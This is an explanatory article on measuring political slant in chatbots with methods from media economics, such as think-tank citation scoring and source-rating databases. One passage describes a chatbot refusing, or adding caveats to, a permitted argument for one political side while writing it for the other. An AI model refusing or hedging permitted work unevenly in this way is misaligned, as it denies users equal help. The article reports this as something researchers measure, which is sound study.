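# Measuring Political Slant in Language Models with Methods from Media Economics

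## What slant is, and why a chatbot can be measured like a newspaper

Political slant is how much more a text or source resembles one political side than the other, relative to a stated baseline that the researcher treats as zero. Economists have measured it in American newspapers and news broadcasts since the early 2000s, mainly by comparing what the outlets publish with what members of Congress say. Researchers now apply the same methods to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

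The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, think the term "slant" began with S. I. Hayakawa, who in 1942 used it to mean creating an impression by including some facts and omitting others. They broadened it to cover any difference in news content that would, other things being equal, raise a reader's support for one side.

### A relative position

*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) illustrates the idea with a battle that American troops fought in the Iraqi city of Samarra in late 2003. Fox News began by reporting that US forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis and captured eight while fending off ambushes. The New York Times began with commanders vowing that the deaths of as many as 54 insurgents would serve as a lesson, and with Iraqis who disputed the toll and spoke of rising anger. Al Jazeera's English website reported that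 the commanders had no proof of their figure and that the only bodies at the city's hospital were those of civilians. All three accounts could be accurate, but each would give its readers a very different impression of the battle.

Gentzkow and colleagues equate slant with bias, which they define by how a change in reporting would move a reader's beliefs. An outlet gathers facts *s* and issues a report *n*, and its reporting strategy σ is the rule that leads from the facts to the report. The facts are evidence about a state of the world that nobody observes directly and that favours either the left or the right. Suppose a reader believes that the outlet follows strategy σ′, and the outlet switches to σ without telling her. If her beliefs now tend to move to the right, σ is biased to the right of σ′. Formally, let μ be the probability that she gives to the right-favouring state after reading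 the report. The switch must shift the whole distribution of μ upward, so that for any threshold the chance of μ exceeding it is at least as high as before. The two strategies must also draw on the same set of possible reports, and any report that is better news for the right than another under σ′ must still be better news under σ.

Suppose that an outlet can hide a scandal but cannot invent one. If one strategy hides more of the right's scandals and fewer of the left's than a second strategy does, it is to the right of the second. This definition only ranks the strategies relative to each other, so it does not show whether either is neutral. "Unbiased" has a clear meaning only in special cases, mainly when the outlet could have reported the facts as it found them and a false report would depart from that. Most reporting involves selecting or summarizing true facts, and in those cases a researcher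 has to choose what counts as neutral.

Slant therefore need not involve error. In *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005), Groseclose and Milyo stress that their definition has "nothing to do with the honesty or accuracy" of an outlet, and they suggest the word "slant" for readers who think "bias" should mean inaccuracy. In one of their examples, from March 2002, the New York Times reported that the US tax authority had raised its audit rate for the working poor and lowered it for people earning more than $100,000. That same month, the Washington Times reported that Congress had set aside $304,000 to restore opera houses, without mentioning that this was a tiny part of the federal budget. Groseclose and Milyo do not dispute the facts in either story, but they argue that liberals are more likely to mention the audits and conservatives the opera houses.

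Under a rival definition, an unbiased journalist reports all the relevant facts, or at least a fair sample of them. The two definitions can conflict. For example, most of the facts about free trade might favour it while moderates in Congress mostly talk about its drawbacks. A journalist who matched the moderates would then score as centrist under Groseclose and Milyo's definition but give a lopsided picture of the evidence. Groseclose and Milyo grant that the rival definition is perhaps the better ideal for a journalist to pursue first, but they object that it is impractical because someone would have to list every fact that bears on a story, and every expert the reporter might have called, before scoring could begin. Researchers adopted the relative definition because they could use it, and its slant scores don't measure whether a text is true.

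Slant does not require intent. It is defined by the content of reports and its effect on readers, and a reporter who mostly knows people of one party can write slanted stories in good faith. Researchers can therefore score a language model's text for slant without settling whether the model has intentions.

### The forms it takes

Slant in the Samarra stories is most visible in the selection of facts. Only Fox mentioned the eight prisoners, and only Al Jazeera mentioned the bodies in the hospital. Slant can also come from the selection of topics, as when a newspaper covers one party's scandals more heavily than the other's.

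A writer can convey a view without stating it by choosing whom to quote. When CBS Evening News covered a plan to expand nuclear power in 2001, it quoted a Sierra Club spokesman who compared the switch from coal to "giving up smoking and taking up crack". The network could quote him accurately and still leave viewers with an environmental group's opinion of the plan.

Two articles can report the same facts from the same sources but use different words. American conservatives who opposed the federal tax on the assets of the dead named it the "death tax". Republican staff trained members of Congress to say that instead of "estate tax", because they thought an estate sounded like something only the wealthy have. Tone is harder to trace to single words. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speech that was well received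 and also contained controversial claims. A sentence that ends with the claims leaves a worse impression than one that ends with the good reception, even though the words are the same.

Finally, an outlet can state a position outright, in an editorial or by endorsing a candidate. In *The Balanced US Press*, Puglisi and Snyder (2015) used newspapers' endorsements on state ballot propositions to measure slant. Parties and interest groups take sides on the same propositions and citizens vote on them, so newspapers can be placed on the same scale as all three.

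Language models can show all of these forms of slant, as well as unequal help, a form that newspapers mostly lack. A chatbot might write a forceful case against socialism when asked, but add caveats to the matching case against capitalism or refuse to write it. Phan and colleagues look for this by sending a model the same request about paired subjects. Either answer might seem defensible alone, so the slant is visible only when the two are compared.

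### Why economists wanted a number

American rules on who may own newspapers and broadcasters rest partly on the assumption that owners shape content, so that many owners will mean many viewpoints. This assumption was hard to test because, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research paper *What Drives the Political Slant of Daily Newspapers?*, there was no objective way to measure where outlets stood. Earlier researchers had mostly read and coded articles by hand, which limited them to a few outlets at a time, too few to separate the influence of owners from that of everyone else.

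At least three things could drive slant. Owners may push their politics even when it reduces profit. Readers may prefer news that agrees with them, so an owner who only wants to sell copies will match the paper's slant to the town's politics. Journalists may write what they believe and accept lower pay for the freedom to do so. Telling these explanations apart requires comparable slant scores for many papers, including some that share an owner but serve different towns. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, the published version of their working paper, computed such scores for 433 daily newspapers and concluded that readers mattered far more than owners.

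Researchers are still studying how much journalists' own preferences affect slant. Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026), in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, followed reporters who changed newspapers. If reporters had no preferences of their own, a reporter who moved from a liberal paper to a conservative one should come to write like the average colleague at the new paper, closing the whole gap in slant between the two papers. If only the reporter's preferences mattered, the reporter's slant should not change. Most of the gap closed, but not all of it. The test required a slant score for each of more than nine million articles.

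Groseclose and Milyo instead wanted to place outlets and politicians on a single scale, so that one could ask whether the New York Times was more liberal than Senator Edward Kennedy.

### The Congressional Record

A comparison with politicians requires a large body of text by people whose politics are known. Studies of the United States usually use the Congressional Record, the official transcript of speeches in the House of Representatives and the Senate, where every speaker has a party and a voting history. Gentzkow and Shapiro also assume that politicians pick the language that serves their agenda, and that a newspaper using the same language will therefore tend to persuade its readers in the same direction.

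The Record also contains procedural formulas, lists of votes, and letters, reports and newspaper articles that members can insert without reading them aloud. Groseclose and Milyo kept the insertions and treated them as though the member had spoken them. Gentzkow and Shapiro wanted only floor speeches, so they removed the insertions, along with block quotations and the words of officers such as the Speaker of the House. Two studies can therefore both take "Congress" as their reference but use somewhat different texts.

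### Why researchers want a number for chatbots

One reason is the size of the audience. Weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% across 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford's account of the Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report. Estimates of the share of US adults who use chatbots for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on how the pollster asks, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project.

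Readers also may not expect a slant. Groseclose and Milyo left editorials out of their data partly because they thought it plausible that a biased outlet posing as centrist would sway people more than an opinion page that doesn't claim to be centrist. Phan and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which users often take for neutral authorities.

The Trump administration has demanded AI "free from ideological bias" but, as the political scientist Andrew Hall observes in *AI's Political Architecture*, has given little guidance on how to define or measure it. Hall considers AI companies closer to authors than to curators because their systems write political text, while social media platforms mostly pass it on. He also argues that contested political questions have no correct answer to grade a model against, so it makes sense to compare outputs with one another, as researchers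 who study media bias do.

When ChatGPT came into wide use in 2023, there were accepted measures of slant for the media but not for language models. Computer scientists had built measures of bias for models, but these depended heavily on the wording of their test sentences and could contradict one another, so borrowing from media economics was an obvious step.

### Where the analogy strains

A newspaper edition is a fixed text, so Gentzkow and Shapiro could search a year of articles in a commercial archive, and anyone with access could repeat the count. A language model produces text only when someone prompts it. Researchers who want a sample have to request it, and in doing so they make many of the choices an assignment editor would make, such as which topics to cover.

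The request is the prompt, meaning all the text the model receives before it starts to write, including any standing instructions from the company that runs it. Whatever its leanings, a model will use different words in response to a prompt about border security than to one about school lunches. Some chatbots also store details from a user's earlier conversations and add them to the prompt. The Algorithms+Elections Project therefore had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with this memory on and twice with it off.

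Even an identical prompt need not produce an identical answer. At each step the model assigns a score *z* to every possible next piece of text, and the software then draws one at random according to probabilities computed from the scores. This is sampling. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how far the draw favours the leading candidates:

probability of option *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

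Suppose the next word will be either "estate", with a score of 2, or "death", with a score of 1. The software picks "estate" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Changing the temperature would therefore change a count of partisan phrases, even though the model itself stayed the same. Very low temperatures remove most of the variation, but in practice not always all of it, so careful studies ask each question many times and average the results.

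The stage of a model's development that a researcher tests also matters. Developers first create a base model by training a network on a huge amount of text until it can continue any passage plausibly. They then train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which turns it into the chat model that the public uses. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), David Rozado examined 20 conversational models and 6 base models, using the Congressional Record as his reference for partisan language. A base model will not reliably answer a question, because more questions may be an equally plausible continuation, so the researcher has to write the prompt as the opening of a document for the model to continue.

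Many chat models also have a search mode that retrieves web pages and cites them in the answer. The slant of such an answer depends partly on what the search returned that day, but researchers can count the citations, much as they count the experts quoted in a news story.

Economists once paid research assistants to read articles, but many recent studies use a model judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's text. The Algorithms+Elections Project used two, from Anthropic and OpenAI, to rate each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without telling them whether the user's memory setting had been on. Model judges make it cheap to score thousands of answers, but they may have their own leanings. Hall objects in particular to companies using their own models to grade their own models.

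### Writing and endorsing

Puglisi (2016), in *Empirical Studies of Media Bias*, divides measures of media bias into explicit and implicit ones. Endorsements are explicit. Implicit measures are based on how closely an outlet's coverage resembles the language of other political actors, how much attention it gives a subject, or its tone.

Research on language models has split along a similar line. Some measures score what a model writes or cites. Citation-based measures use the organisations and websites that appear in the text, phrase-based measures use the frequency of expressions typical of each party, and others use tone or the choice of arguments. Questionnaire probes instead give a model survey or quiz items and score the answers it selects. A newspaper chooses when to endorse and whom, whereas a model given a questionnaire responds to propositions that someone else chose, often with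 no option to abstain. Its choice between "agree" and "disagree" may not match the slant of an energy policy briefing it would write for the same user.

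## Inferring slant from the think tanks an outlet cites

Newspapers quote think tanks and advocacy groups, and so do politicians in their speeches. Groseclose and Milyo used this overlap to place 20 American news outlets on the same left-right scale as members of Congress. They scored each outlet by estimating the position of a legislator who would cite the groups in the same proportions. The method relies on the voting records of the legislators who cite a group, so researchers don't have to decide whether the Brookings Institution, say, is liberal or centrist.

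### The ADA scale

Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal lobbying group, picks a set of votes in Congress each year and rates members by how often they took the liberal side, from 0 for never to 100 for always. A member who did so on 15 of 20 votes would score 75.

The votes change every year and differ between the House and the Senate, so a 60 in one year or chamber may not mean the same as a 60 in another. If ADA happens to pick votes on which moderates side with liberals, scores rise although nobody has changed position. Groseclose had earlier worked with Steven Levitt and James Snyder on a correction for this. They assumed that the scale can shift up or down and can stretch, and they undid both:

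adjusted score = (raw score − shift) / stretch

The adjustment uses a separate shift and stretch for each chamber in each year. Groseclose and Milyo put all scores on the 1999 House scale, where centrist members score about 50, and averaged each member's adjusted scores from 1993 to 1999. Representative Maxine Waters, a California Democrat, averaged 99.6, Senator Arlen Specter, a moderate Republican, 51.3, and Representative Tom DeLay, a conservative Republican leader, 4.7. The average Democrat scored 84.3 and the average Republican 16.1.

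### Counting the citations

The authors took a list of 200 prominent think tanks and policy groups from a website and searched the Congressional Record from 1993 to 2002 for citations of them. The list includes both research institutes and membership organisations such as the National Rifle Association and the NAACP, a civil rights group. Research assistants then looked for the same groups in news stories. Because some of the coding called for judgement, supporters of Al Gore coded about half the data and supporters of George W. Bush coded the other half.

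Groseclose and Milyo wanted only citations that treat a group as a disinterested expert. They dropped citations made only to criticise a group, which were about 5% of those in Congress and 1% of those in the media. They also dropped citations that attach an ideological label, as in "even the conservative Heritage Foundation favors this bill", which were about 2% in Congress and 5% in the media. A report that a group had filed a lawsuit or elected new officers counted only if it included a quotation about policy. They excluded editorials partly because editorial writers are often sarcastic, and a coder who missed the sarcasm would record an attack as an endorsement.

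Excluding citations that carry an ideological label affects the scores. The New York Times labelled conservative groups more often than liberal ones, so the exclusion removes more of its conservative sources. Including labelled citations lowers its score by 3.8 points. Fox News' *Special Report* tended to label liberal groups more often, and including labelled citations raises its score by 1.8 points. Groseclose and Milyo regard uneven labelling as a form of bias in itself, so they prefer the scores that exclude these citations.

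The average score of the legislators who cite a group usually matches the group's reputation: 20.0 for the Heritage Foundation, 53.3 for Brookings and 82.0 for the Children's Defense Fund. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), usually considered liberal, is an exception at 49.8. It opposed a campaign finance bill that many conservatives also opposed, and Senator Mitch McConnell alone accounted for more than an eighth of its citations in Congress. Without him, its average is 55.9. The ACLU's score therefore reflects when politicians found it useful to cite, which may not match its politics as a whole.

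### From citations to a score

Suppose that a legislator with adjusted ADA score *x* is choosing a group to cite. In the model, citing group *j* has a value to the legislator of

*a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*x* + a random term

The number *b*ⱼ describes how the group's appeal changes as legislators become more liberal, and *a*ⱼ is the part of its appeal that does not vary with *x*. The random term stands for everything else that might affect a particular choice. Under the distribution that Groseclose and Milyo assume for it, the probability that a citation goes to group *j* is

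*P*(*j* | *x*) = exp(*a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*x*) / Σₖ exp(*a*ₖ + *b*ₖ*x*)

where the sum runs over all the groups. This is the same kind of formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities for the next word. Statisticians call it a multinomial logit. When one compares two groups, the sum cancels:

ln[*P*(*j* | *x*) / *P*(*k* | *x*)] = (*a*ⱼ − *a*ₖ) + (*b*ⱼ − *b*ₖ)*x*

The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a legislator's citations of one group to citations of the other. It changes by the same amount for each additional point of ADA score.

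Suppose members who score 20 cite groups A and B in the ratio 1:4, and members who score 80 cite them in the ratio 4:1. Only differences between groups matter, so we can set B's two parameters to zero, and the log-odds of citing A over B are then *a* + *bx*, where *x* is the score. They equal ln(1/4) = −1.386 at a score of 20 and ln 4 = 1.386 at a score of 80. The slope *b* is therefore 2.773/60, or about 0.0462 per point, and *a* is about −2.31. If a newspaper cites A twice as often as B, its log-odds are ln 2 = 0.693, and solving −2.31 + 0.0462*x* = 0.693 gives *x* = 65. Interpolating between the percentages instead of the log-odds would have given about 67. If the newspaper's ratio came from 300 citations, the standard error of its score would be about 2.7 points, even if the line were known exactly.

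With real data the line is unknown too, so Groseclose and Milyo estimated everything together. Let *n* be the number of times that a legislator *i* or an outlet *m* cites group *j*, and let *c*ₘ be the outlet's unknown score. They searched for the values of *a*ⱼ, *b*ⱼ and *c*ₘ that maximise

Σᵢ Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ ln *P*(*j* | *x*ᵢ) + Σₘ Σⱼ *n*ₘⱼ ln *P*(*j* | *c*ₘ)

This is maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the values that make the observed citations most probable. The legislators' scores *x*ᵢ are known, so the first sum shows how citing habits vary with ideology. The second gives the position on the scale that best accounts for each outlet's habits. Both sums contain the same *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ, so the model assumes that a group appeals equally to a reporter and a legislator at the same position.

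The estimates rank the groups only relative to one another. The authors set Heritage's parameters to zero, and choosing another group would have left the outlets' scores unchanged. Brookings has a *b* of 0.038, and the more conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI) has a *b* of 0.026. Because of this difference, the odds of citing Brookings rather than AEI slightly more than double over the 68 points from the average Republican to the average Democrat.

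Computing separate parameters for all 200 groups would have taken more than two weeks, so Groseclose and Milyo kept the 44 groups that the media cited most and merged the rest into six bundles, sorted by the average score of the legislators citing them. When they varied the number of bundles from two to eight, the outlets' average score stayed between about 61 and 64. Counting sentences instead of citations, which gives long quotations more weight than short ones, changed the results more. The Washington Post's score fell from 66.6 to 56.7, and the Washington Times came out more liberal than ABC's *Good Morning America*. After the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg pointed to anomalies in the sentence counts, Groseclose and Milyo stopped giving them equal prominence with citations.

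In Language Log's *Linguistics, politics, mathematics* (2005), the linguist Mark Liberman objected to the form of the model. For a member who scores 0, the most conservative score, the term *b*ⱼ*x* is zero for every group. If *a*ⱼ measures a group's quality and fame, the most conservative members choose their sources on quality alone, while liberals also care about ideology. Liberman called this "preposterous". In his invented example, a liberal and a conservative think tank of equal quality are worth 190 and 110 to a member who scores 100, but both are worth 100 to a member who scores 0.

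Several readers replied that the problem disappears on a scale centred on zero. They were right, and one can see why by rewriting the expression:

*a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*x* = (*a*ⱼ + 50*b*ⱼ) + *b*ⱼ(*x* − 50)

The two sides are equal, so they give the same citation probabilities and the same media scores. In the two-group example, members who score 0 cite B about ten times as often as A, a very strong ideological preference that appears in *a*. Liberman suspected this when he predicted that the estimates of quality would pick up some conservatism, and Groseclose and Milyo's description of *a*ⱼ as non-ideological could cause confusion here. Liberman also expected the media scores to be distorted, but that does not follow.

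### The scores

| Outlet or reference point | Period of news coverage | ADA score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, news pages | January–May 2002 | 85.1 | 3.9 |
| *Average Democrat in Congress* | | 84.3 | |
| New York Times | July 2001–May 2002 | 73.7 | 1.6 |
| CBS Evening News | 1990–2003 | 73.7 | 1.6 |
| Washington Post | January–May 2002 | 66.6 | 2.5 |
| NPR *Morning Edition* | 1992–2003 | 66.3 | 1.0 |
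| *Average of the 20 outlets* | | 62.6 | |
| ABC *World News Tonight* | 1994–2003 | 61.0 | 1.7 |
| PBS *NewsHour* | 1999–2003 | 55.8 | 2.3 |
| *Estimated centrist voter* | | 50.1 | |
| Fox News' *Special Report* | 1998–2003 | 39.7 | 1.9 |
| Washington Times | January–May 2002 | 35.4 | 2.7 |
| *Average Republican in Congress* | | 16.1 | |

Eighteen of the 20 outlets scored to the left of the centrist voter. The New York Times was close to Senator Joe Lieberman, a moderate Democrat with a score of 74.2, and more than twice as far from the centre as *Special Report*. But every outlet except the Wall Street Journal fell between the averages of the two parties, so most were less partisan than a typical member of Congress.

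Groseclose and Milyo located the centrist voter by averaging the mean scores of the House and Senate from 1995 to 1999. They weighted senators by the population of their states and added imaginary, very liberal members for Washington, D.C., which has no voting members. When they used a more liberal centre of 54.0, based on the Congresses of 1975 to 1994, the same 18 outlets were still to its left.

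The Journal's score surprised many people because its editorial page is firmly conservative, but the score covers only news stories. Groseclose and Milyo point out that 29% of Democrats said they trusted the paper, compared with 23% of Republicans, and that a study of economic headlines had also found its news pages relatively liberal. The Drudge Report, a website run by the conservative Matt Drudge, scored a moderately liberal 60.4 because 306 of its 311 citations came from other outlets' articles that he linked to, and only five came from his own reports.

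Scores in the middle depend heavily on the model's assumption that citing habits change smoothly, along a straight line, between the two parties, because few senators have scores there. Sixteen of the 20 outlets scored between 33 and 67, but only three of the 100 senators had ADA scores in that range in 1999. For much of the 1990s, about 18 did.

The standard errors also leave out some of the uncertainty. Gross, Shalizi and Gelman (2011), in *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn*, describe the method as a chain that estimates legislators' positions from their votes, groups' positions from the legislators who cite them, and outlets' positions from the groups they cite. An error at one step can carry over to the next. The three also doubt that legislators and advocacy groups are neutral measures. A politician slightly left of centre might cite a centrist group because there is no group closer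 to her views.

### Do reporters and legislators cite for the same reasons?

Suppose that reporters find group A twice as useful as legislators do for a nonpolitical reason, such as its staff returning calls quickly. In the two-group example, a newspaper with the politics of a member who scores 50 would then cite A and B in the ratio 2:1 instead of 1:1. The estimate would put the newspaper at 65, and the citation counts would not reveal the mistake. The error equals the natural logarithm of the extra appeal divided by the slope, here 0.693/0.0462 = 15 points.

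An error of this kind matters less for comparing outlets. If every newsroom finds A equally convenient, all of their scores move by 15 points and the distances between them stay the same. The error matters more for the claim that the media as a whole lean left, because that claim depends on comparing reporters with legislators.

Reporters and legislators cite different groups. The outlets cited Brookings 1,392 times and the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, 63 times. Members of Congress cited Brookings 320 times and the National Taxpayers Union 566 times. Political differences could explain some of this gap, but so could differences between the two jobs.

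In *Why Do Politicians Cite Think Tanks?*, on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Orin Kerr argued that politicians and journalists cite think tanks for different reasons. Politicians want to persuade, so they look for the most respectable source that agrees with them, while journalists want to inform, so they look for sources that represent the reasonable range of opinion. Kerr expected the two kinds of citation to correlate, since a liberal journalist may think that range lies further to the left, but he saw no reason for a centrist journalist's citations to match a centrist politician's.

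In a version of their paper quoted by Econlib, an economics website, Groseclose and Milyo wrote that they expected journalists' citations to be much more balanced than legislators', because journalists have a norm of presenting both sides. Such a norm would pull scores toward the middle. In the two-group example, a newspaper that always quoted A and B together would score 50, even if it always gave A the last word. This may be one reason so few outlets fell outside the party averages.

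Groseclose answered Kerr by estimating how much journalists want to persuade. He reasoned that an outlet trying only to inform would score 50, and one trying only to persuade would score 100, like the representative of a district where voters were about as Democratic as reporters are. The average outlet scored 65 in his calculation, about a third of the way from 50 to 100. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assumptions Built into the Proof of Media Bias* (2011), Kerr replied that nothing justified comparing reporters with that one representative, or assuming that the score rises in proportion to the wish to persuade. The calculation is also a poor defence of the study because it assumes that the study is correct.

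The political scientist Brendan Nyhan proposed three ways in which the two kinds of citation might differ. He described the first two in 2005 in *The problems with the Groseclose/Milyo study of media bias* and later added a third.

His first explanation is that reporters may consult a specialist about a technical matter without seeking an opposing view, and that more of the recognised specialists may work at centrist or liberal organisations. For example, a reporter might ask the liberal Center on Budget and Policy Priorities to explain a tax provision and see no need to call Heritage. If legislators mostly want support for their own views, they will cite such specialists less often. The media would then score as liberal even if reporters chose among the experts at random.

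Groseclose and Milyo treat this as a problem of think tank quality. They accept that outlets would look too liberal if journalists valued quality more than legislators did and the liberal groups were better, but note that outlets would look too conservative if the conservative groups were better. To test this, they recorded whether a group was closed to public membership, whether it gave staff titles such as "fellow" or "economist", and whether its headquarters were away from K Street, the Washington street known for lobbying firms. They then re-estimated the scores, allowing for the media to favour groups with these features. The average score changed by no more than three points, and the changes were not statistically significant.

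An obvious weakness of the test is that the first two features put the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group, in the same category as the RAND Corporation, as Nyhan (2012) points out in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?* He argues that several conservative organisations copied the look of research institutes without the commitment to research. In 2005 he had suggested counting scholarly citations or staff with doctorates instead. Groseclose's book *Left Turn* (2011) compared doctorates, noting how many experts at the conservative Hoover Institution and AEI had one. Nyhan replied that a doctorate may not be the best measure of the policy knowledge reporters need, since many of those experts were academics outside day-to-day debates in Washington. His reply is reasonable, but it leaves his explanation without an agreed test.

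Nyhan's second explanation is marketing: Heritage works hard to supply members of Congress with material. If that effort succeeds, members will cite Heritage more than reporters do, and the outlets will look liberal by comparison. Groseclose responded that his scores correlate with Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase-based scores, but the comparison covers only six newspapers.

Nyhan quotes Media Matters, a liberal organisation that monitors the press, on a related problem. Only the listed groups count, so a story can be balanced and still register as one-sided. A report on discrimination might quote the NAACP and an individual who disagrees with it, since the list contains no opposing organisation. If a story quotes a senator on one side and a think tank scholar on the other, only the scholar is added to the outlet's total. Legislators also argue against people who are not on the list, so the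 effect on a score depends on whether reporters include unlisted opponents more often than legislators do, and on which side.

Groseclose and Milyo argued that their method was unlikely to have a large error common to all outlets. If it made every outlet look too liberal, the three nearest the centre, *NewsHour*, CNN's *NewsNight* and *Good Morning America*, would really be conservative. Yet John Kerry's campaign accepted moderators from these outlets for three of the four debates in 2004. This is suggestive at most, because a campaign may agree to a moderator for many reasons, including the moderator's reputation.

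### Unequal periods and unstable estimates

Nyhan's third explanation is that the study covered different outlets over different periods. Groseclose and Milyo chose each outlet's period to yield at least 300 citations, so they used four months of the Wall Street Journal but more than 13 years of CBS Evening News. The Journal's publisher, Dow Jones, complained that the newsworthiness of different groups could vary greatly over such different spans.

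The periods studied for several newspapers also fell largely after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the government's response dominated the news. A reporter covering the treatment of prisoners might quote a Bush administration official and then Amnesty International. The method counts only the Amnesty citation, so frequently quoting a Republican administration could make a newspaper appear more liberal. This would distort comparisons between outlets studied in different periods, which a preference shared by all newsrooms would not.

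John Gasper reanalysed the original data in overlapping four-year periods. According to Good Authority's *More on the Groseclose-Milyo Measure of Media Bias* (2011), he found that outlets looked liberal in the early 1990s but conservative by the beginning of the next decade. All of the outlets he analysed appeared more moderate or more conservative in the later periods. A single score for the whole period hides this movement. The news may have moved right, but a change in which groups legislators cited could also have shifted every outlet's score, perhaps because control of Congress or the issues before it had changed.

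Gasper also tested how much the results depended on one group. Groseclose and Milyo argue that an unbalanced list of think tanks should not bias the scores, because it affects the citations of both legislators and reporters. Similarly, they say, a sample with too many tall people would still show how arm length varies with height. The logit formula supports their argument, because the ratio in which someone cites two groups does not depend on which other groups are on the list. If the model is right, removing a group should make the scores less precise but should not push them all in one direction. When Groseclose and Milyo removed the ACLU, the average score barely changed, from 62.6 to 62.8.

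When Gasper removed the National Taxpayers Union, the group that members of Congress cited most, outlets' scores fell by an average of nearly nine points. In the original results, the average outlet was only 12.5 points from the centrist voter. The union publishes an annual rating of every member of Congress, which may be more useful in a floor speech than in a news story. If so, reporters looked considerably more liberal because they rarely cited this one group, a choice that may have had little to do with their politics.

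## Measuring the slant of the sources that chatbots cite

Most studies of the links that chatbots attach to their answers in search mode count citations, as Groseclose and Milyo did, but take each source's position from a database that scores websites from left to right, rather than inferring it from the members of Congress who cite the source. They then average the scores.

The databases cover far more sources than the Congressional Record could. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) found links to 83,533 websites in the answers of 12 search models, and members of Congress have probably never mentioned most of them.

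### From citations to an average

Suppose a chatbot cites website *j* a total of *n*ⱼ times, and the database gives the site a score of *s*ⱼ. The citation-weighted mean is

*S* = Σⱼ *n*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σⱼ *n*ⱼ

If sites are scored from −10 (left) to +10 (right), a chatbot that cites a site scored 0 six times, a site scored −4 three times and a site scored +5 once has a mean citation score of (0 − 12 + 5)/10 = −0.7. Ten citations of a site scored −0.7 would give the same mean, so the mean does not measure how widely the scores are spread. It also leaves out any site that the database does not rate.

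Groseclose and Milyo's estimate contains a similar average. In their model, *b*ⱼ describes how a think tank's appeal changes as legislators become more liberal, and the best-fitting score *c* for an outlet satisfies

Σⱼ *n*ⱼ*b*ⱼ / Σⱼ *n*ⱼ = Σⱼ *P*(*j* | *c*)*b*ⱼ

The left-hand side is the citation-weighted mean of *b* for the groups that the outlet cites. The right-hand side is the mean that the model predicts for a legislator with score *c*. Their method takes an average and then finds the legislator whose citations would produce the same average. Studies of chatbots do only the first step. These studies report results in the database's own units, so a mean of −0.4 does not correspond to any senator's voting record, and the makers of the database choose the zero point.

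### Raters and audiences

Some databases, such as Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), rely on raters. MBFC scores news publishers from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). According to *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), a publisher's positions on economic policy and its social values each make up 35% of the score, while the balance of its straight news and the bias of its editorials each make up 15%. MBFC therefore gives straight news little weight, whereas Groseclose and Milyo left out editorials. The two methods could give quite different scores to a newspaper with a conservative editorial page and liberal news pages, as Groseclose and Milyo found the Wall Street Journal to be.

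Raters use judgement and do not always agree on how far a source leans. Media Bias/Fact Check rates the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, 6.0, or "Right". AllSides, another rating organisation, rates it "Lean Right" but has only low or initial confidence in the label.

Other databases infer a site's leaning from its audience. DomainDemo, which Yang used, draws on more than 1.5 million Twitter users whose accounts researchers matched to voter registration records. Scores run from −1, for sites shared mostly by Democrats, to +1, for sites shared mostly by Republicans. The dataset covers more than 129,000 sites, and its creators found that its scores agree closely with those of MBFC and AllSides.

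An audience score describes the people who share a site, and they may have reasons for sharing it other than its politics. The score is also based on American audiences, even for foreign sites. Yang classified sites scoring below −0.33 as left and those above 0.33 as right. By that rule, the New York Times, CNN and the Guardian were all centrist, while the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business outlet RBC were on the left. RBC's label presumably reflects which Americans link to it, and may have little to do with its place in Russian politics.

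### Which way the sources lean

Yang's data came from AI Search Arena, a platform where people asked two search models a question and picked the better answer. Between March and May 2025, it collected about 24,000 conversations containing 366,087 citations. Only 9% of the citations were to news outlets, and the shares below refer to those news citations.

| Company (models of March–May 2025) | Left | Centre | Right |
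|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% |

(Yang's text gives the centre shares of Perplexity and Google the other way round, but then neither company's shares would add up to 100%.)

Perplexity cited left-leaning outlets about 20 times as often as right-leaning ones, and the ratio was higher at the other two. Yang calls this a "pronounced liberal bias", though most citations went to centrist outlets. In 35% of cases, OpenAI's models cited Reuters or the Associated Press, both of which count as centrist.

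Gentzkow and Shapiro found that readers' demand for like-minded news explains much of newspapers' slant. Yang looked for a similar demand among chatbot users in 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user chose a winner. Users preferred longer answers, but the leaning of the cited outlets made no significant difference to their choices. This may be because few of the questions were about politics.

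*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also found that sources leaned left, in a larger test. The researchers ran 55,936 queries, most of them derived from trending topics of July and August 2025, through six AI search engines and through ordinary Google and Bing. For all eight, the sources' mean and median scores were below zero, on the left side of MBFC's scale. Of the sites that Gemini 2.5 Flash cited, 6.4% scored below −5.

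Finer comparisons between the engines are risky. Wikipedia accounted for about a third of the rated citations, so changing its score by one point would move the overall mean by about a third of a point. MBFC supplied only a category for 51% of the ratings, and Zhang and colleagues filled in the category's average.

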